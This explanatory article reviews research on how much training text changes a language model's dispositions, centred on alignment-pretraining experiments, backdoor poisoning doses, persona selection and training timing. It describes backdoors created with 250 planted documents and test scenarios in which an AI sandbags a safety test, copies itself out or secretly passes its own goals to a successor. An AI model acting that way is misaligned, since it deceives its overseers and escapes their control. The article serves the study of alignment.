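# How Much Pretraining Data It Takes to Change a Language Model's Dispositions

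## How a dose of training data and a change in disposition are measured

A large language model, the kind of neural network behind chat assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT, produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its training text gives it knowledge and also dispositions, which are tendencies to choose, say or value one thing over another across many situations. Examples include how readily it deceives, refuses a request, trusts a stranger or goes along with being switched off. Researchers who study how much text it takes to change a disposition have borrowed two terms from pharmacology. The dose is the amount of a given kind of text in training, and the response is the change in the disposition relative to a matched model trained without that text.

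### From documents to an assistant

Models process text as tokens, short strings that are often a word or part of one. A document is one continuous text, such as a news article, a forum thread or a file of code. In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the model receives the opening of a document and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the actual next token slightly more probable. The algorithm makes one adjustment, called a gradient step, for each batch of documents. The result is a base model, which can continue a recipe or an argument on a forum but has no settled character.

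Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it on example conversations, then often on pairs of better and worse answers, then by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. Midtraining, which comes between pretraining and post-training, still uses documents, but selected ones.

The stages of training differ greatly in size. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe a family of open models trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens in pretraining, 100 billion in midtraining, and another 50 to 100 billion to train the models to handle long inputs. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar sequence with 7.1 trillion pretraining tokens. Post-training uses far less data. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained smaller models on 550 billion tokens of documents and then on roughly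 4 billion tokens of example conversations.

The boundaries between training stages are partly a matter of convention. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that midtraining has no standard definition, and uses the term for any phase between pretraining and post-training, usually shorter than pretraining and longer than finetuning. Developers also move data between stages. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on six open models, describes adding records of agents at work well before post-training, where such data usually goes. The same dose may therefore be classed as pretraining in one study and midtraining in another.

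### Why a description can change behaviour

A model can learn to answer in German from training on statements about German answers, as well as from examples of them. Berglund, Cooper Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, finetuned GPT-3 on descriptions of seven invented chatbots, including one named Pangolin that replies in German. The training data contained no German replies, but when a prompt asked for Pangolin's answer to an ordinary question, the model could give it in German.

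This worked only when the training set varied the wording of the descriptions. Accuracy was about zero when the same descriptions were repeated, but training succeeded when the researchers wrote each one in 300 different ways. Even with the size of the dataset fixed, making a tenth of the examples paraphrases raised accuracy clearly above the 2% of an untrained model. Larger models did better. Models succeeded only partly when the prompt named just the company behind the chatbot, which required them to combine two facts.

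This is usually called out-of-context reasoning, because the relevant facts are not in the prompt. *Tell, don't show* (2023) distinguishes two ways it could happen. The model may combine remembered facts when it answers, or it may have already derived the conclusion during training and stored it. In the other direction, training on behavior can change how a model describes itself. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) recounts work in which models trained on consistently risky choices later described themselves as risky.

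Training on descriptions can also affect how a model responds to later training. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) found that GPT-4o first trained on a description of a chatbot's behaviour showed more of that behaviour after further training on examples. A test run straight after training on the descriptions could miss part of such an effect.

One explanation of this is the persona selection view, which Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) set out in *The Persona Selection Model* and credit to many earlier writers. To predict a speech or a forum argument well, a model has to represent who is talking. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents. On the persona selection view, pretraining teaches a model many personas, and post-training selects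 and refines one of them, the Assistant. A document about how AI systems behave is then evidence about what the Assistant is like, much as an example conversation is.

Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4 the start of a sentence about hiding its secret goal and let the model finish it. The model wrote that its goal was to make paperclips, a stock motif of stories about AI takeover that post-training is very unlikely to have rewarded. They also cite emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that appears after training on a narrow set of bad examples such as insecure code. Someone who slips security holes into other people's software is probably not a decent assistant in other respects, so training on that code changes the model's whole character.

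In the comments on *the persona selection model* on the forum LessWrong, a reader objected that a model trained on insecure code would also have seemed to confirm the view if it had stayed harmless, because most people who write such code are merely careless. A co-author replied that the flaws in the training code were inserted for no apparent reason, which doesn't look like carelessness, and pointed to a cleaner case in which models trained to use archaic bird names began answering as if they lived in the nineteenth century. The reader conceded that the bird result was harder to explain away but still wanted predictions made in advance.

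That demand seems fair, and it matters here because the view predicts the direction of an effect but not its size. Another commenter proposed an experiment to measure the size. Researchers would write documents about two invented assistants who both like the beach but otherwise have different tastes, train the model to like the beach, and count how many more documents about one of them it takes before the model adopts that assistant's other tastes too. It is also unclear how long the view will hold. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a summary for general readers, raises the possibility that longer and more intensive post-training will make assistants less persona-like.

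### Units of dose

A dose can be a count of documents, a count of tokens, or a share of the corpus. The document count matters to someone who has to write or plant the documents. The token count takes their length into account. The share is *nL/T* for *n* documents with an average length of *L* tokens in a corpus of *T* tokens.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that 250 planted documents were enough to create a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only after a trigger phrase. The documents averaged 1,680 tokens, for a total of 420,000. That total was 0.0035% of the roughly 12 billion tokens used to train the smallest model and 0.00016% of the 260 billion used to train the largest, so the same number of documents differed more than twentyfold as a share of the training data.

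Tice and colleagues added text about AI behaviour equal to about 1% of the 500 billion pretraining tokens. That is about 5 billion tokens, or about 12,000 times the poisoning dose. Their synthetic documents averaged about 740 tokens, so they added nearly 7 million documents.

Even "share" is ambiguous, because it can mean a share of documents or a share of tokens. Minder and colleagues inserted short reflections on values into about 10% of their documents, but the reflections averaged 53 tokens, so they made up only 0.55% of the tokens.

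| Experiment | Documents | Tokens | Corpus | Share of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues, largest model | 250 | 420,000 | 260 billion | 0.00016% |
| Souly and colleagues, smallest model | 250 | 420,000 | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| Minder and colleagues | 51.4 million (with an inserted reflection) | 2.7 billion | 500 billion | 0.55% |
| Tice and colleagues | about 6.8 million | 5 billion | 500 billion | about 1% |

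A dose given as a percentage depends on which training tokens are counted in the total. In one variant, Tice and colleagues trained a finished base model on a further billion tokens, half of them synthetic. The synthetic tokens made up 50% of that last stage but only about 0.1% of everything the base model had been trained on. Studies that finetune an existing model usually report the share of the last stage, which makes their percentages look far larger than those of pretraining studies.

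Repetition also complicates the count. A training mix may repeat documents or upsample them, raising the share of one kind of text, as Ettinger and colleagues note about their own mix. A million tokens could be a thousand documents seen once or ten documents seen a hundred times each, and the Pangolin result is a reason not to treat those as the same dose.

Dose can also be measured as the number of gradient steps that include the data. Souly and colleagues found that when they put more poisoned documents in each batch, the model needed more of them in total to learn the behaviour. They guess that learning it takes a certain number of successive gradient steps, and fifty poisoned documents in one batch produce only one step.

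### Measures of response

The measure that takes the least work to run is a forced choice. Tice and colleagues wrote 4,174 short scenarios, each with one aligned and one misaligned action. The misalignment rate is the share of scenarios in which the model picks the misaligned action. They asked every question in eight formats, covering both orders of the answers, because models can favour an option for its position. The test works on base models and gives precise numbers, but it is a single-turn quiz, and the researchers describe it as a measure of propensity, not of what a model could carry out.

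A forced choice also cannot record indifference. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) let 24 models answer "equal preference" or "depends" when comparing values in the abstract. Individual models gave one of these answers between 48% and 100% of the time. If a dose slightly shifts the preferences of a nearly indifferent model, a forced-choice test could therefore make it look as if the model's values changed a lot.

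Mahajan and colleagues also compared models' stated and revealed preferences. *Alignment Revisited* (2025) defines the first as the principles a model endorses in general terms and the second as the pattern of its decisions in concrete cases. Mahajan and colleagues found that the correlation between the two depends heavily on the answer options. For one large Llama model, it rose from about 0.2 to 0.7 when they allowed neutral answers to the abstract questions. When they also allowed neutral answers in the concrete dilemmas, the correlation fell to around zero or below for many models.

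Free-form answers don't limit the model to fixed options, but they have to be graded, usually by another model. A common scheme scores each answer from 0 to 100 and counts anything below 30 as misaligned. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) reports that, for the same set of answers, a training method reduced misalignment by an average of 1.6 percentage points with a cut-off of 20 and 6.7 points with a cut-off of 40. The direction of the effect held in at least 96% of 75 matched runs, but its size depended largely on the cut-off.

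Scores are also more consistent when the test has more questions. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) compared scores across training and found discrepancies of 16 to 17 points on a 100-point scale with 24 questions, even though the model had answered each one 100 times. With more than 200 questions, the discrepancies were 2 to 5 points.

Economic games measure behaviour numerically without a judge. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) finetuned copies of one model on documents that portrayed the users of AI assistants as either helpful to others or exploitative. In their trust game, the model has 10 dollars, any sum it sends to another player triples, and the other player may return some of it. When shown a user with a record of ten fair exchanges, the model trained on the "exploitative" corpus sent 3.70 dollars and the model trained on the "helpful" corpus sent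 about 8.60. The two models expected almost the same return, 14.90 and 15.20 dollars, so a study that recorded only these forecasts would have found no effect.

Agent scenarios come closest to real use. Kumar and colleagues also had five agents share a simulated fishery for up to twelve months, with private plans and public discussion. The dose interfered with the measurement, because models that had just been trained on documents sometimes wrote more documents when they should have made a move. The researchers gave every model they tested, including the untreated one, 100 steps of reinforcement learning on tool use, which reduced these failures but did not eliminate them. They therefore measured the response to the dose after some extra training, and only coarsely, since each condition had 15 runs.

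### Curves, controls and seeds

The shape of the curve of response against dose determines what counts as "enough" data. Some curves have a threshold, a dose below which no response is visible. Souly and colleagues saw no working backdoor with 100 documents and a reliable one with 250, so the threshold for that attack lies between those doses. Above a threshold, the slope is the added response per unit of dose, or per tenfold increase when doses span a wide range. Saturation is the point beyond which more text adds little response.

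The dose at which an effect saturates depends on the measure. Kumar and colleagues tested doses of 0, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100% of a fixed finetuning budget. Agreement with the claim that users are exploitative rose from 13.3% at a 0% dose to 64.4% at 1%, so the next hundredfold increase could add at most 36 points. A second version of the corpus, which left out descriptions of how assistants behave, produced the same 64.4% agreement, but the model trained on it sent strangers about a dollar more in the trust game.

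An effect can also weaken as the dose grows. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) describes training a model on documents that present misbehaviour as confined to a special mode, to keep the model from misbehaving in ordinary use. Increasing the data from 300 million to 1.8 billion tokens did not reliably strengthen this protection, possibly because models learn the description of the misbehaviour better than the condition that limits it to the special mode.

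More extreme content does not make up for a smaller dose either. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) ranks four harmful datasets by how explicit the harm is. Training on bad medical advice produced broad misalignment in 21.7% of answers, compared with 6.4% for reckless advice on extreme sports, the most explicit set.

Measuring only two doses does not show how the effect changes with dose. Tice and colleagues found a misalignment rate of 45% without documents about well-behaved AI and 9% when those documents made up 1% of the corpus. A straight line fits both points, but so does a curve that falls to 9% at a dose of 0.01% and stays flat, or one that reaches its minimum at 0.3% and is rising again by 1%. The comparison establishes that the documents have an effect, but not the smallest dose that is sufficient.

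Attributing a change in disposition to a dose of training data requires a matched control, because any further training changes a model, whatever the text is about. In the trust game with no record to go on, both of Kumar and colleagues' trained models sent strangers more money than the original model did, including the one that had read about exploiters. The exploiter corpus seems to have made that model more trusting if it is compared with the original, but less trusting if it is compared with the model trained on the "helpful" corpus. The second comparison is better because the researchers generated both corpora from the same 1,625 scenarios and varied only the motive. Minder and colleagues matched their controls by keeping the harmful documents in the training data of the model that was not supposed to learn from them and switching off learning on those documents' tokens, so that every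 batch stayed identical.

Without such matching, even a large number of results reveals little about the effect of dose. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) finds almost no relation between the amount of training data and the score across 1,449 methods that AI agents devised, for most of the failures they targeted. But the methods also differed in objective, filtering and settings, and the paper states that adding data to any one of them might still have helped.

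A random seed fixes the chance elements of a training run, such as the starting parameters or the order of the data, and two runs that differ only in their seed can produce models with different dispositions. Souly and colleagues trained each of their 24 main configurations with three seeds. Kumar and colleagues also used three seeds, and in a game where the model gives money away, the results for the "exploitative" corpus varied considerably between seeds. Tice and colleagues trained one model per condition, and each run took about 20,000 hours of computing on high-end chips. Their error bars come from the eight ways of asking the question, so they show how much wording affects one trained model's results, but not how much a second training run would have differed.

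## Pretraining models with more or less text about how AI systems behave

The cleanest way to measure how text about AI affects a model is to pretrain several models from scratch and vary only that text. Tice and colleagues ran the first controlled experiment of this kind to test the hypothesis of self-fulfilling misalignment. People have written a great deal about AI systems that deceive their makers and seize power. The hypothesis is that a model may learn from this text how an AI is likely to behave, and then behave that way when a prompt identifies it as an AI.

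### Origins of the hypothesis

The name comes from an essay that Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, published in March 2025. Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem* reports Turner's observation that much of the misbehaviour in current models closely matches what blog posts and papers had already described. The writers may have predicted it correctly, researchers may find only the misbehaviour they look for, or the writing may have helped to cause it. Turner still called the last idea "pretty hypothetical", but there was at least one suggestive case. Anthropic reported that during training Claude 4 sometimes took on the persona of a deceptive AI from the company's own published research, probably because transcripts from that research were in the training data.

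The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, expected pretraining text about AI behavior to have only a minor effect. Critics had told the group to stop publishing scenarios like this in case they came true. Its reply, *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, argues that pretraining has only a minority influence on a model's values and that post-training matters much more. For instance, Claude seems to share its maker's interest in animal rights, although most people who write on the internet care less about the subject. The best experimental evidence at the time came from finetuning a model on documents about AI cheating. Finetuning makes documents far more salient than they would be in the middle of a pretraining corpus, yet even simple post-training removed most of the effect.

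The AI Futures Project added that the hypothesis would be good news if true, because developers could then train a model on a million stories about well-behaved AIs. Tice and colleagues in effect tried this, with about seven million documents.

### Four training corpora

The four main models each have 6.9 billion parameters and were trained on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. The midtraining data included a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions so that the models would know the format of the test. The unfiltered model was trained on all of this data, and the filtered model was trained on the same data with most of the text about AI removed. The other two were trained on the unfiltered data plus synthetic documents, which made up about 1% of the tokens in both stages. The documents showed AI systems behaving badly for the misalignment-upsampled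 model and behaving well for the alignment-upsampled model.

The four models are not quite perfectly matched. For the unfiltered model, the researchers applied the new midtraining to a model pretrained for an earlier project. The upsampled models were trained on their data in a different order, which can itself change a model somewhat.

The filter applied two keyword rules. The first removed any document that contained one of 221 terms, including "Skynet", "OpenAI" and "RLHF". The second removed documents that combined a word for an intelligent machine or other entity, such as "robot", with a negative word such as "kills" or "dangerous". Tice and colleagues labelled 529 documents by hand to test the list. They wanted it to catch all 230 that showed AIs or other non-human minds in conflict with people, while flagging less than a tenth of the corpus. The final list flagged 9.30% of the pretraining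 data and 7.88% of the midtraining data. They replaced the removed documents with randomly chosen repeats of the remaining ones, so the filtered model trained on as many tokens as the others.

The 9.30% figure overstates how much of the data is about misbehaving AI, because the researchers deliberately accepted many false alarms in order to miss as little as possible. The filter removed, for example, a podcast transcript that is mostly an advertisement for a networking course, with a few lines about war between humans and another intelligent species. It also removed a good deal of writing on software, biology and military affairs. The filtered model lost about 46 billion tokens, of which an unknown and possibly small part was relevant.

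### Documents written to match the test

Tice and colleagues created the test questions first. They gave Claude Opus 4.5 a set of 136 texts on AI safety, including company blog posts, essays, podcast transcripts and the whole of *AI 2027*, and asked it to write scenarios based on the risks in each. This produced 2,671 "article" questions. Another 1,503 questions came from the ten chapters of a textbook on AI safety. In one article question, based on *AI 2027*, the model being tested is designing its own successor. It can give the successor the goals its developers specified, or pass on its own goals and make the successor look compliant to evaluators.

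For each article question, other language models then wrote an average of 2,815 documents in which an AI in a similar situation takes the aligned action, and 2,780 in which it takes the misaligned one. The documents took the form of research papers, news reports, lectures, textbook chapters, film synopses and passages from thrillers. The models were told to explain why the AI acted as it did and rejected the alternative, to present the decision as a result of the AI's preferences, and to avoid repeating the wording of the answer options.

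In one of the aligned thrillers, an AI that has escaped human control simulates seizing power, then decides to examine its own goals instead. In a misaligned one, an AI named Nysa plays down its abilities during a safety test so that its overseers will not restrict it. The collection contains 14.9 million documents and about 11 billion tokens, split roughly evenly between aligned and misaligned text. Generating text with the commercial models cost about $500 per billion tokens. At that price, the text added to one model's training data costs less than $3,000, while training the model costs about $35,000.

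Tice and colleagues created no documents for the textbook questions so that they could test whether any effect would carry over to scenarios the training text had not covered.

### What the base models chose

The table gives each model's misalignment rate, in percent, before and after post-training. The post-trained models had a prompt describing them as helpful, honest and harmless assistants.

| Model | Base, article questions | Base, textbook questions | Post-trained, article questions | Post-trained, textbook questions |
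|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45 | 40 | 34 | 31 |
| Filtered | 31 | 22 | 28 | 23 |
| Misalignment-upsampled | 51 | 40 | 21 | 15 |
| Alignment-upsampled | 9 | 6 | 9 | 7 |

Among the base models, removing text about AI lowered the rate by 14 points on the article questions and 18 on the textbook questions. Neither the filtered nor the unfiltered model had seen synthetic documents, so training on documents that prepared a model for the test cannot explain the difference. Adding about 1% aligned text lowered the rate by 36 points on the article questions and 34 on the textbook questions. Adding about 1% misaligned text raised the rate by 6 points on the article questions and did not change it on the textbook questions.

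A model that answered at random would score 50%, so the unfiltered model, at 45%, showed almost no preference. A model that always picked the first option would also score 50%, because the researchers asked every question with the options in both orders. The unfiltered model had the strongest bias towards one position, so part of the gap between it and the filtered model might come from responding less to the content of the options rather than from favouring the bad ones more. This can't explain the alignment-upsampled model's 9%, because a model can only score that low by telling the two kinds of action apart and choosing the same kind nearly every time.

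### Why good text did more than bad text

Tice and colleagues suggest that the filtered model had little basis for recognizing what was wrong with, say, copying itself to an outside server, because its training data included hardly any text about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The aligned documents often show an AI considering a harmful action and rejecting it for stated reasons, which exposes the model to both the action and the reasons against it. They see a parallel in work on toxic language, where some exposure to toxic text seems to help a model learn what to avoid.

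They also trained a model on filtered data with the aligned documents added. It scored 4% on both sets of questions, compared with 9% and 6% for the model trained on unfiltered data with the same documents added. So ordinary text about AI still raised the rate a little, but a much smaller amount of aligned text offset most of its effect. The difference between these two models largely disappeared after post-training. This is convenient for developers, since adding documents is much easier than finding and removing a tenth of a corpus without losing anything useful.

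The asymmetry may also come from the mix of text already on the web. Among the documents that the researchers labelled for the filter, naturally occurring descriptions of well-behaved AI were rare. The aligned documents may have multiplied the amount of such text many times over, while the misaligned ones added to the many existing stories about dangerous machines. If the response depends on the proportional increase in a kind of text, the aligned documents would have a larger effect. This is a guess, because the experiment did not measure how much of either kind the corpus already contained.

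The small effect of the misaligned text is also uncertain. The misalignment-upsampled model's rate fell substantially in the first 2,000 steps of midtraining, even though the share of misaligned documents in its data stayed the same. Tice and colleagues could not explain the drop and found no obvious error in their setup. In other models, which received misaligned documents only towards the end of training, the rate on article questions rose to 67% or more. Text about misaligned AI can evidently have a large effect, and the 51% in the table may be due in large part to an anomaly in one training run.

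### Stories about kind machines

A large amount of positive text about AI was not enough by itself. Tice and colleagues tried two collections of fiction in midtraining, both on filtered data. The first contained 881 million tokens from 5,219 public-domain works rewritten to include a good AI, such as a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a cheerful and steadfast AI companion. The second contained 346 million tokens from 28,872 stories about a virtuous being named only by an invented symbol. Both did far worse than the scenario documents, which made up about 500 million tokens of midtraining.

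The three doses contain similar numbers of tokens but very different numbers of documents. At the scenario documents' average length, 500 million tokens make up nearly 700,000 documents, more than a hundred times the number of rewritten books. Most of a novel is about plot, scenery and other characters, while nearly every sentence of a scenario document is about what an AI did and why. The researchers think this density may explain the gap. They also acknowledge that the scenario documents resemble the test more closely, and that a model of this size may be unable to generalize from a kind companion on a raft to a decision about sabotaging its successor.

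More encouragingly, the model trained on the fiction had a lower misalignment rate than the unfiltered model when a prompt told it that it was the invented being. But its training data had also been filtered, which lowers the rate anyway, so the stories may account for only part of the difference.

### After post-training

All four models then went through the same post-training on 2.15 million example conversations, repeated once, and about 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. With the helpful-honest-harmless prompt, the unfiltered model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time and the alignment-upsampled model 9%, so the gap between them shrank from 36 percentage points to 25. With no description of the model in the prompt, the rates were 35% and 13%.

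The effect of ordinary web text about AI faded more. The 14-point gap between the unfiltered and filtered models shrank to 6 points with the helpful-honest-harmless prompt and to 4 with no description. With a third prompt, which tells the model only that it is an AI assistant, the gap was 10 points. Compared with no description, this prompt raised the unfiltered model's rate from 35% to 41% and hardly changed the filtered model's. That roughly fits the hypothesis, because being told that it is an AI should matter most to a model that has learned bad things about AIs. But the misalignment-upsampled model, which was trained on the most text about bad AIs, had a rate of 27% with or without that sentence.

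More surprisingly, the misalignment-upsampled model ended up better aligned than the unfiltered one under every prompt. With the helpful-honest-harmless prompt, its misalignment rate was 21% on the article questions, 13 points below the unfiltered model's, and it was 17 points below on the textbook questions. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that learns a clear representation of bad behaviour early is easier to train out of it later. That may be right, but they did not test it. The finding does not hold for misaligned text in general, because models that received misaligned documents only late in training remained more misaligned than the unfiltered model after post-training. Still, a base model's misalignment rate can be a poor guide to how the finished assistant will compare with others.

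The 25-point gap after identical post-training is some evidence against the AI Futures Project's view that post-training matters far more than pretraining. But this post-training was not aimed at the behaviour in the test. About 150,000 of the conversations concerned safety, but they dealt mainly with toxic content and dangerous requests from users, whereas the test is about deception and power-seeking by the AI itself. The researchers blame this mismatch for the slight rise in the alignment-upsampled model's rate, from 9% to 13%, when the prompt did not describe the model. They also left out reinforcement learning, on which the AI Futures Project expects companies to spend a growing share of their computing power.

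A comparison with other open models of similar size supports the same conclusion. With the helpful-honest-harmless prompt, OLMo 2 chose the misaligned action in 8% of the article questions and Olmo 3 in 13%. Neither was trained on the aligned documents, yet both did about as well as the alignment-upsampled model. They were trained on far more data and had different or longer post-training, so it is hard to say which of these made the difference. Still, a model can evidently score low on this test without the aligned documents, and the unfiltered model's 34% is a high baseline. GPT-5.2, a much stronger commercial model, scored below 1%.

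### Resistance to further training

Developers often finetune a finished assistant for a new task, which can undo its safety training. To test whether the effect of the documents would survive such finetuning, Tice and colleagues trained the models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python exercises. The misalignment rates stayed roughly where post-training had left them. Earlier work had suggested that models tend to drift back towards the dispositions they acquired in pretraining, but Tice and colleagues found no sign of this.

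The researchers also finetuned each of the four models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice about extreme sports, narrow data that causes emergent misalignment. All four models became broadly misaligned, and no pretraining corpus gave consistent protection. Asked what it would do as ruler of the world, the alignment-upsampled model finetuned on financial advice recommended "absolute censorship". Billions of tokens about well-behaved AI had changed the model's default behavior but had not made it hard to overturn. If pretraining had given the model a firmly good persona, the model might have resisted the finetuning more.

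### Costs and side effects

The alignment-upsampled model averaged 45% on seven standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction-following, compared with 49% for the unfiltered model. Most of the loss came from a few tests, including everyday physical reasoning, where the model's score fell from 66% to 55%, and easy science questions, where it fell from 85% to 74%. Its instruction-following score did not change.

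The aligned content probably did not cause these losses. The misalignment-upsampled model did just as badly on physical reasoning, at 54%. The model that combined filtering with aligned documents lost nothing on that test but fell from 35% to 24% on grade-school mathematics, where the unfiltered model with aligned documents had dropped only to 30%. This uneven pattern looks more like variation between training runs, or an effect of data order, than a consistent loss from training on aligned documents.

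The documents greatly changed the models' answers to safety questions but had little effect on their broader personality. On an 8,000-item questionnaire, the base models barely differed in the "Big Five" traits, such as extraversion and conscientiousness. The alignment-upsampled base model scored lower than the unfiltered one on Machiavellianism and psychopathy, but post-training removed most of the differences in these traits.

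### How far the evidence reaches

Each condition had only one training run, so the 6-point rise from misaligned text could easily be noise. Scores on single capability tests moved by around ten points for no clear reason, and the misalignment rate may be just as unstable. The fall from aligned text was much larger, and it recurred. Tice and colleagues trained six base models with the aligned documents, in different combinations of filtering and timing, and all six scored below 10% on the article questions. Some of these models share an earlier stage of training, so they are not six independent runs, but together they make it very unlikely that the fall was due to chance.

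The model's score improved nearly as much on the held-out textbook questions as on the article questions. If the model had merely learned the right answer to each scenario from the 2,815 documents per question, its score on the textbook questions should have improved much less. The effect of filtering also appears on both sets. The effect of misaligned text appears only on the article questions, so learned answers could still explain that result.

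The textbook questions are still very similar to the article questions, because the same model wrote both sets in the same format and on many of the same themes. In the examples that Tice and colleagues print, the misaligned option often includes an excuse, introduced by "since" or "reasoning that", while the aligned option often includes a drawback that the AI accepts, introduced by "even though". A model could do well on both sets by learning that an AI in a story about AI safety reports to its overseers despite the drawbacks, which would be a real disposition but a narrower one than good behaviour in general.

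A few of the labels are also debatable. In one question, following an instruction to keep the contents of a system prompt confidential counts as misaligned. GPT-5.2 scores below 1%, which suggests that such cases are rare.

The experiment could not test how far the disposition extends beyond questions of this type, because models of this size cannot manage long tasks with tools. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports a trial of the same documents on a larger model. The models ranked in the same order on these questions, with smaller gaps, but did not differ consistently in realistic chats or agent tasks.

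It is also unknown how little aligned text would be enough, since the four main models received either no aligned documents or about 1%. Two results suggest that less than 1% might have been enough. Base models that received about a tenth as much aligned text, all of it late in training, scored even lower on misalignment than those that received it throughout, though the timing also differed. Misalignment rates also usually settled early in midtraining, well before the models had seen all the synthetic text in that stage. Tice and colleagues take this as some evidence that a much smaller amount could have produced similar rates.

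## Giving the same data early or late in training

The models that did well on a tenth as much aligned text also received it later than the main models, so both the amount and the timing differed. Timing matters in practice. If text about good behaviour works only when included from the start of pretraining, a developer has to commit to it before the most expensive stage of training begins. If it works equally well at the end, the developer can add it to a finished base model, test the result and try again.

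Later training can overwrite what a model learned earlier, which is a reason to put important text last. *From Model Training to Model Raising* (2025) instead recommends designing the data around chosen values from the first token. It argues that ordinary pretraining produces a mixture of personas with no core values, and that it may be too late for deep alignment by the time post-training begins.

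Some evidence from models' internal activity fits the second view. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) tracked the activity patterns that correspond to traits such as evil or sycophancy during the pretraining of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model. Minder and colleagues, who share an author with that paper, summarize it as finding that these patterns emerge early and persist. But this is evidence about when a model can represent a trait, and an assistant's own traits could still be unsettled at that point.

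### The same documents at three stages

Tice and colleagues trained two more models that saw aligned documents only late in training. For one, they spread about 500 million tokens of these documents through the 50 billion tokens of midtraining. For the other, they used the same 500 million after midtraining, as half of a final stage of one billion tokens. The main alignment-upsampled model had the 500 million in midtraining plus 5 billion during pretraining, eleven times as much in total. They did the same with misaligned documents.

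The table gives misalignment rates on the article questions, in percent. The last two columns are for post-trained models, the first with no description of the model in the prompt and the second with the helpful-honest-harmless prompt.

| Documents | When | Synthetic tokens | Base | No description | Helpful-honest-harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 44.7 | 34.9 | 33.5 |
| Aligned | Throughout | 5.5 billion | 9.2 | 13.2 | 9.3 |
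| Aligned | Midtraining | 0.5 billion | 6.0 | 24.2 | 13.8 |
| Aligned | Final step | 0.5 billion | 0.9 | 15.2 | 9.4 |
| Misaligned | Throughout | 5.5 billion | 50.8 | 26.9 | 20.9 |
| Misaligned | Midtraining | 0.5 billion | 67.2 | 44.6 | 42.3 |
| Misaligned | Final step | 0.5 billion | 73.5 | 45.7 | 42.6 |

In the base models, data given late in training had a larger effect in both directions than data given early, even though the late models were trained on far less of it. Half a billion tokens at the end of training brought the misalignment rate below 1%.

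After post-training, adding the documents only in the final step still worked almost as well as adding them throughout, at 15.2% against 13.2%. Generating the documents for the final step would cost about $250 at the price Tice and colleagues paid. Adding them late also spares the developer a new pretraining run, and the models trained this way did slightly better on the seven capability tests, averaging 47% against 45%.

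The model given the documents in midtraining did much worse, at 24.2%, nine points behind the model given the same documents in the final stage. The documents were also more concentrated in the final stage, where they made up half of each batch for about 240 gradient steps, compared with about 1% of each batch over roughly 12,000 steps in midtraining. I would treat the nine-point gap with caution, though.

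 With the helpful-honest-harmless prompt the gap is only four points, and among models trained on filtered data it disappears under that prompt.

The table also allows a rough estimate of what the early text contributed. The "throughout" and "midtraining" models received the same synthetic documents in midtraining, so they differ mainly in the 5 billion tokens that only the "throughout" model was trained on before that. In the base models, this extra text did not appear to help, since the rate was 9.2% with it and 6.0% without it. After post-training, however, the "throughout" model was 11 points better.

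Early misaligned documents had a similar effect, lowering the rate after post-training from 44.6% to 26.9%. Seeing stories about AI decisions early in training seems to have made post-training more effective, whichever way the AI decided. This fits the researchers' suggestion that post-training can more easily remove behaviour a model learned to represent early. The comparison is imperfect because the "throughout" models also read their ordinary data in a different order.

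### Reflections from the first token

Minder and colleagues designed their experiment to test the effect of timing and found a large advantage for starting early. In their method, Synthetic Persona Pretraining, the desired character appears in the corpus as a commentator.

The researchers start with 500 billion tokens of ordinary documents and a constitution of 35 articles on subjects such as honesty, harm and the use of power. A classifier scores every document for harmfulness from 0 to 5. The researchers select all documents that score 3 or more, plus a random sample of benign documents totaling the same number of tokens. Together these make up about 10% of the documents.

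Another language model then reads each selected document up to a random point and writes a short first-person reflection on it, citing relevant articles of the constitution. The reflection goes into the document at that point, after a marker that will later introduce the assistant's answers in conversations. The model in training learns to predict both the document and the reflection, but it cannot use the reflection when predicting the rest of the document.

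The reflections are short, but generating them took about 13,000 GPU-hours, roughly twice as many as pretraining the larger model took. Many of them are about harmless text. When Claude Opus 4.6 rechecked a sample of documents with the highest harm score, it confirmed 2.7% as severe and judged 61% benign.

One model trained on the reflections throughout pretraining. A second trained on the plain documents until the last tenth of pretraining, which the researchers call midtraining, and then on the same reflections. A third trained on the reflections at both times, and two controls trained on none, one of them with learning switched off on harmful documents. All five then had the same post-training on 300,000 conversations whose answers had been rewritten to express the constitution's values.

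Some of the late model's weakness could come from how its training ended, not just from when it saw the reflections. Training on the reflections replaced the normal final stage of pretraining, in which the learning rate (which controls the size of each adjustment to the parameters) falls to zero. During the replacement stage, the model learned only from the reflections, with the documents as context, and took about 73,000 gradient steps instead of the usual 25,000.

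### Values and refusals

The first test measured how well models followed the constitution without seeing it. Each of 678 scenarios offered four plausible actions, only one of which complied. Among the 3-billion-parameter models, the one given reflections early in training chose correctly 66.7% of the time, compared with 55.2% for the untreated model. On the 217 hardest scenarios, it scored about 14 percentage points higher than the model given them late.
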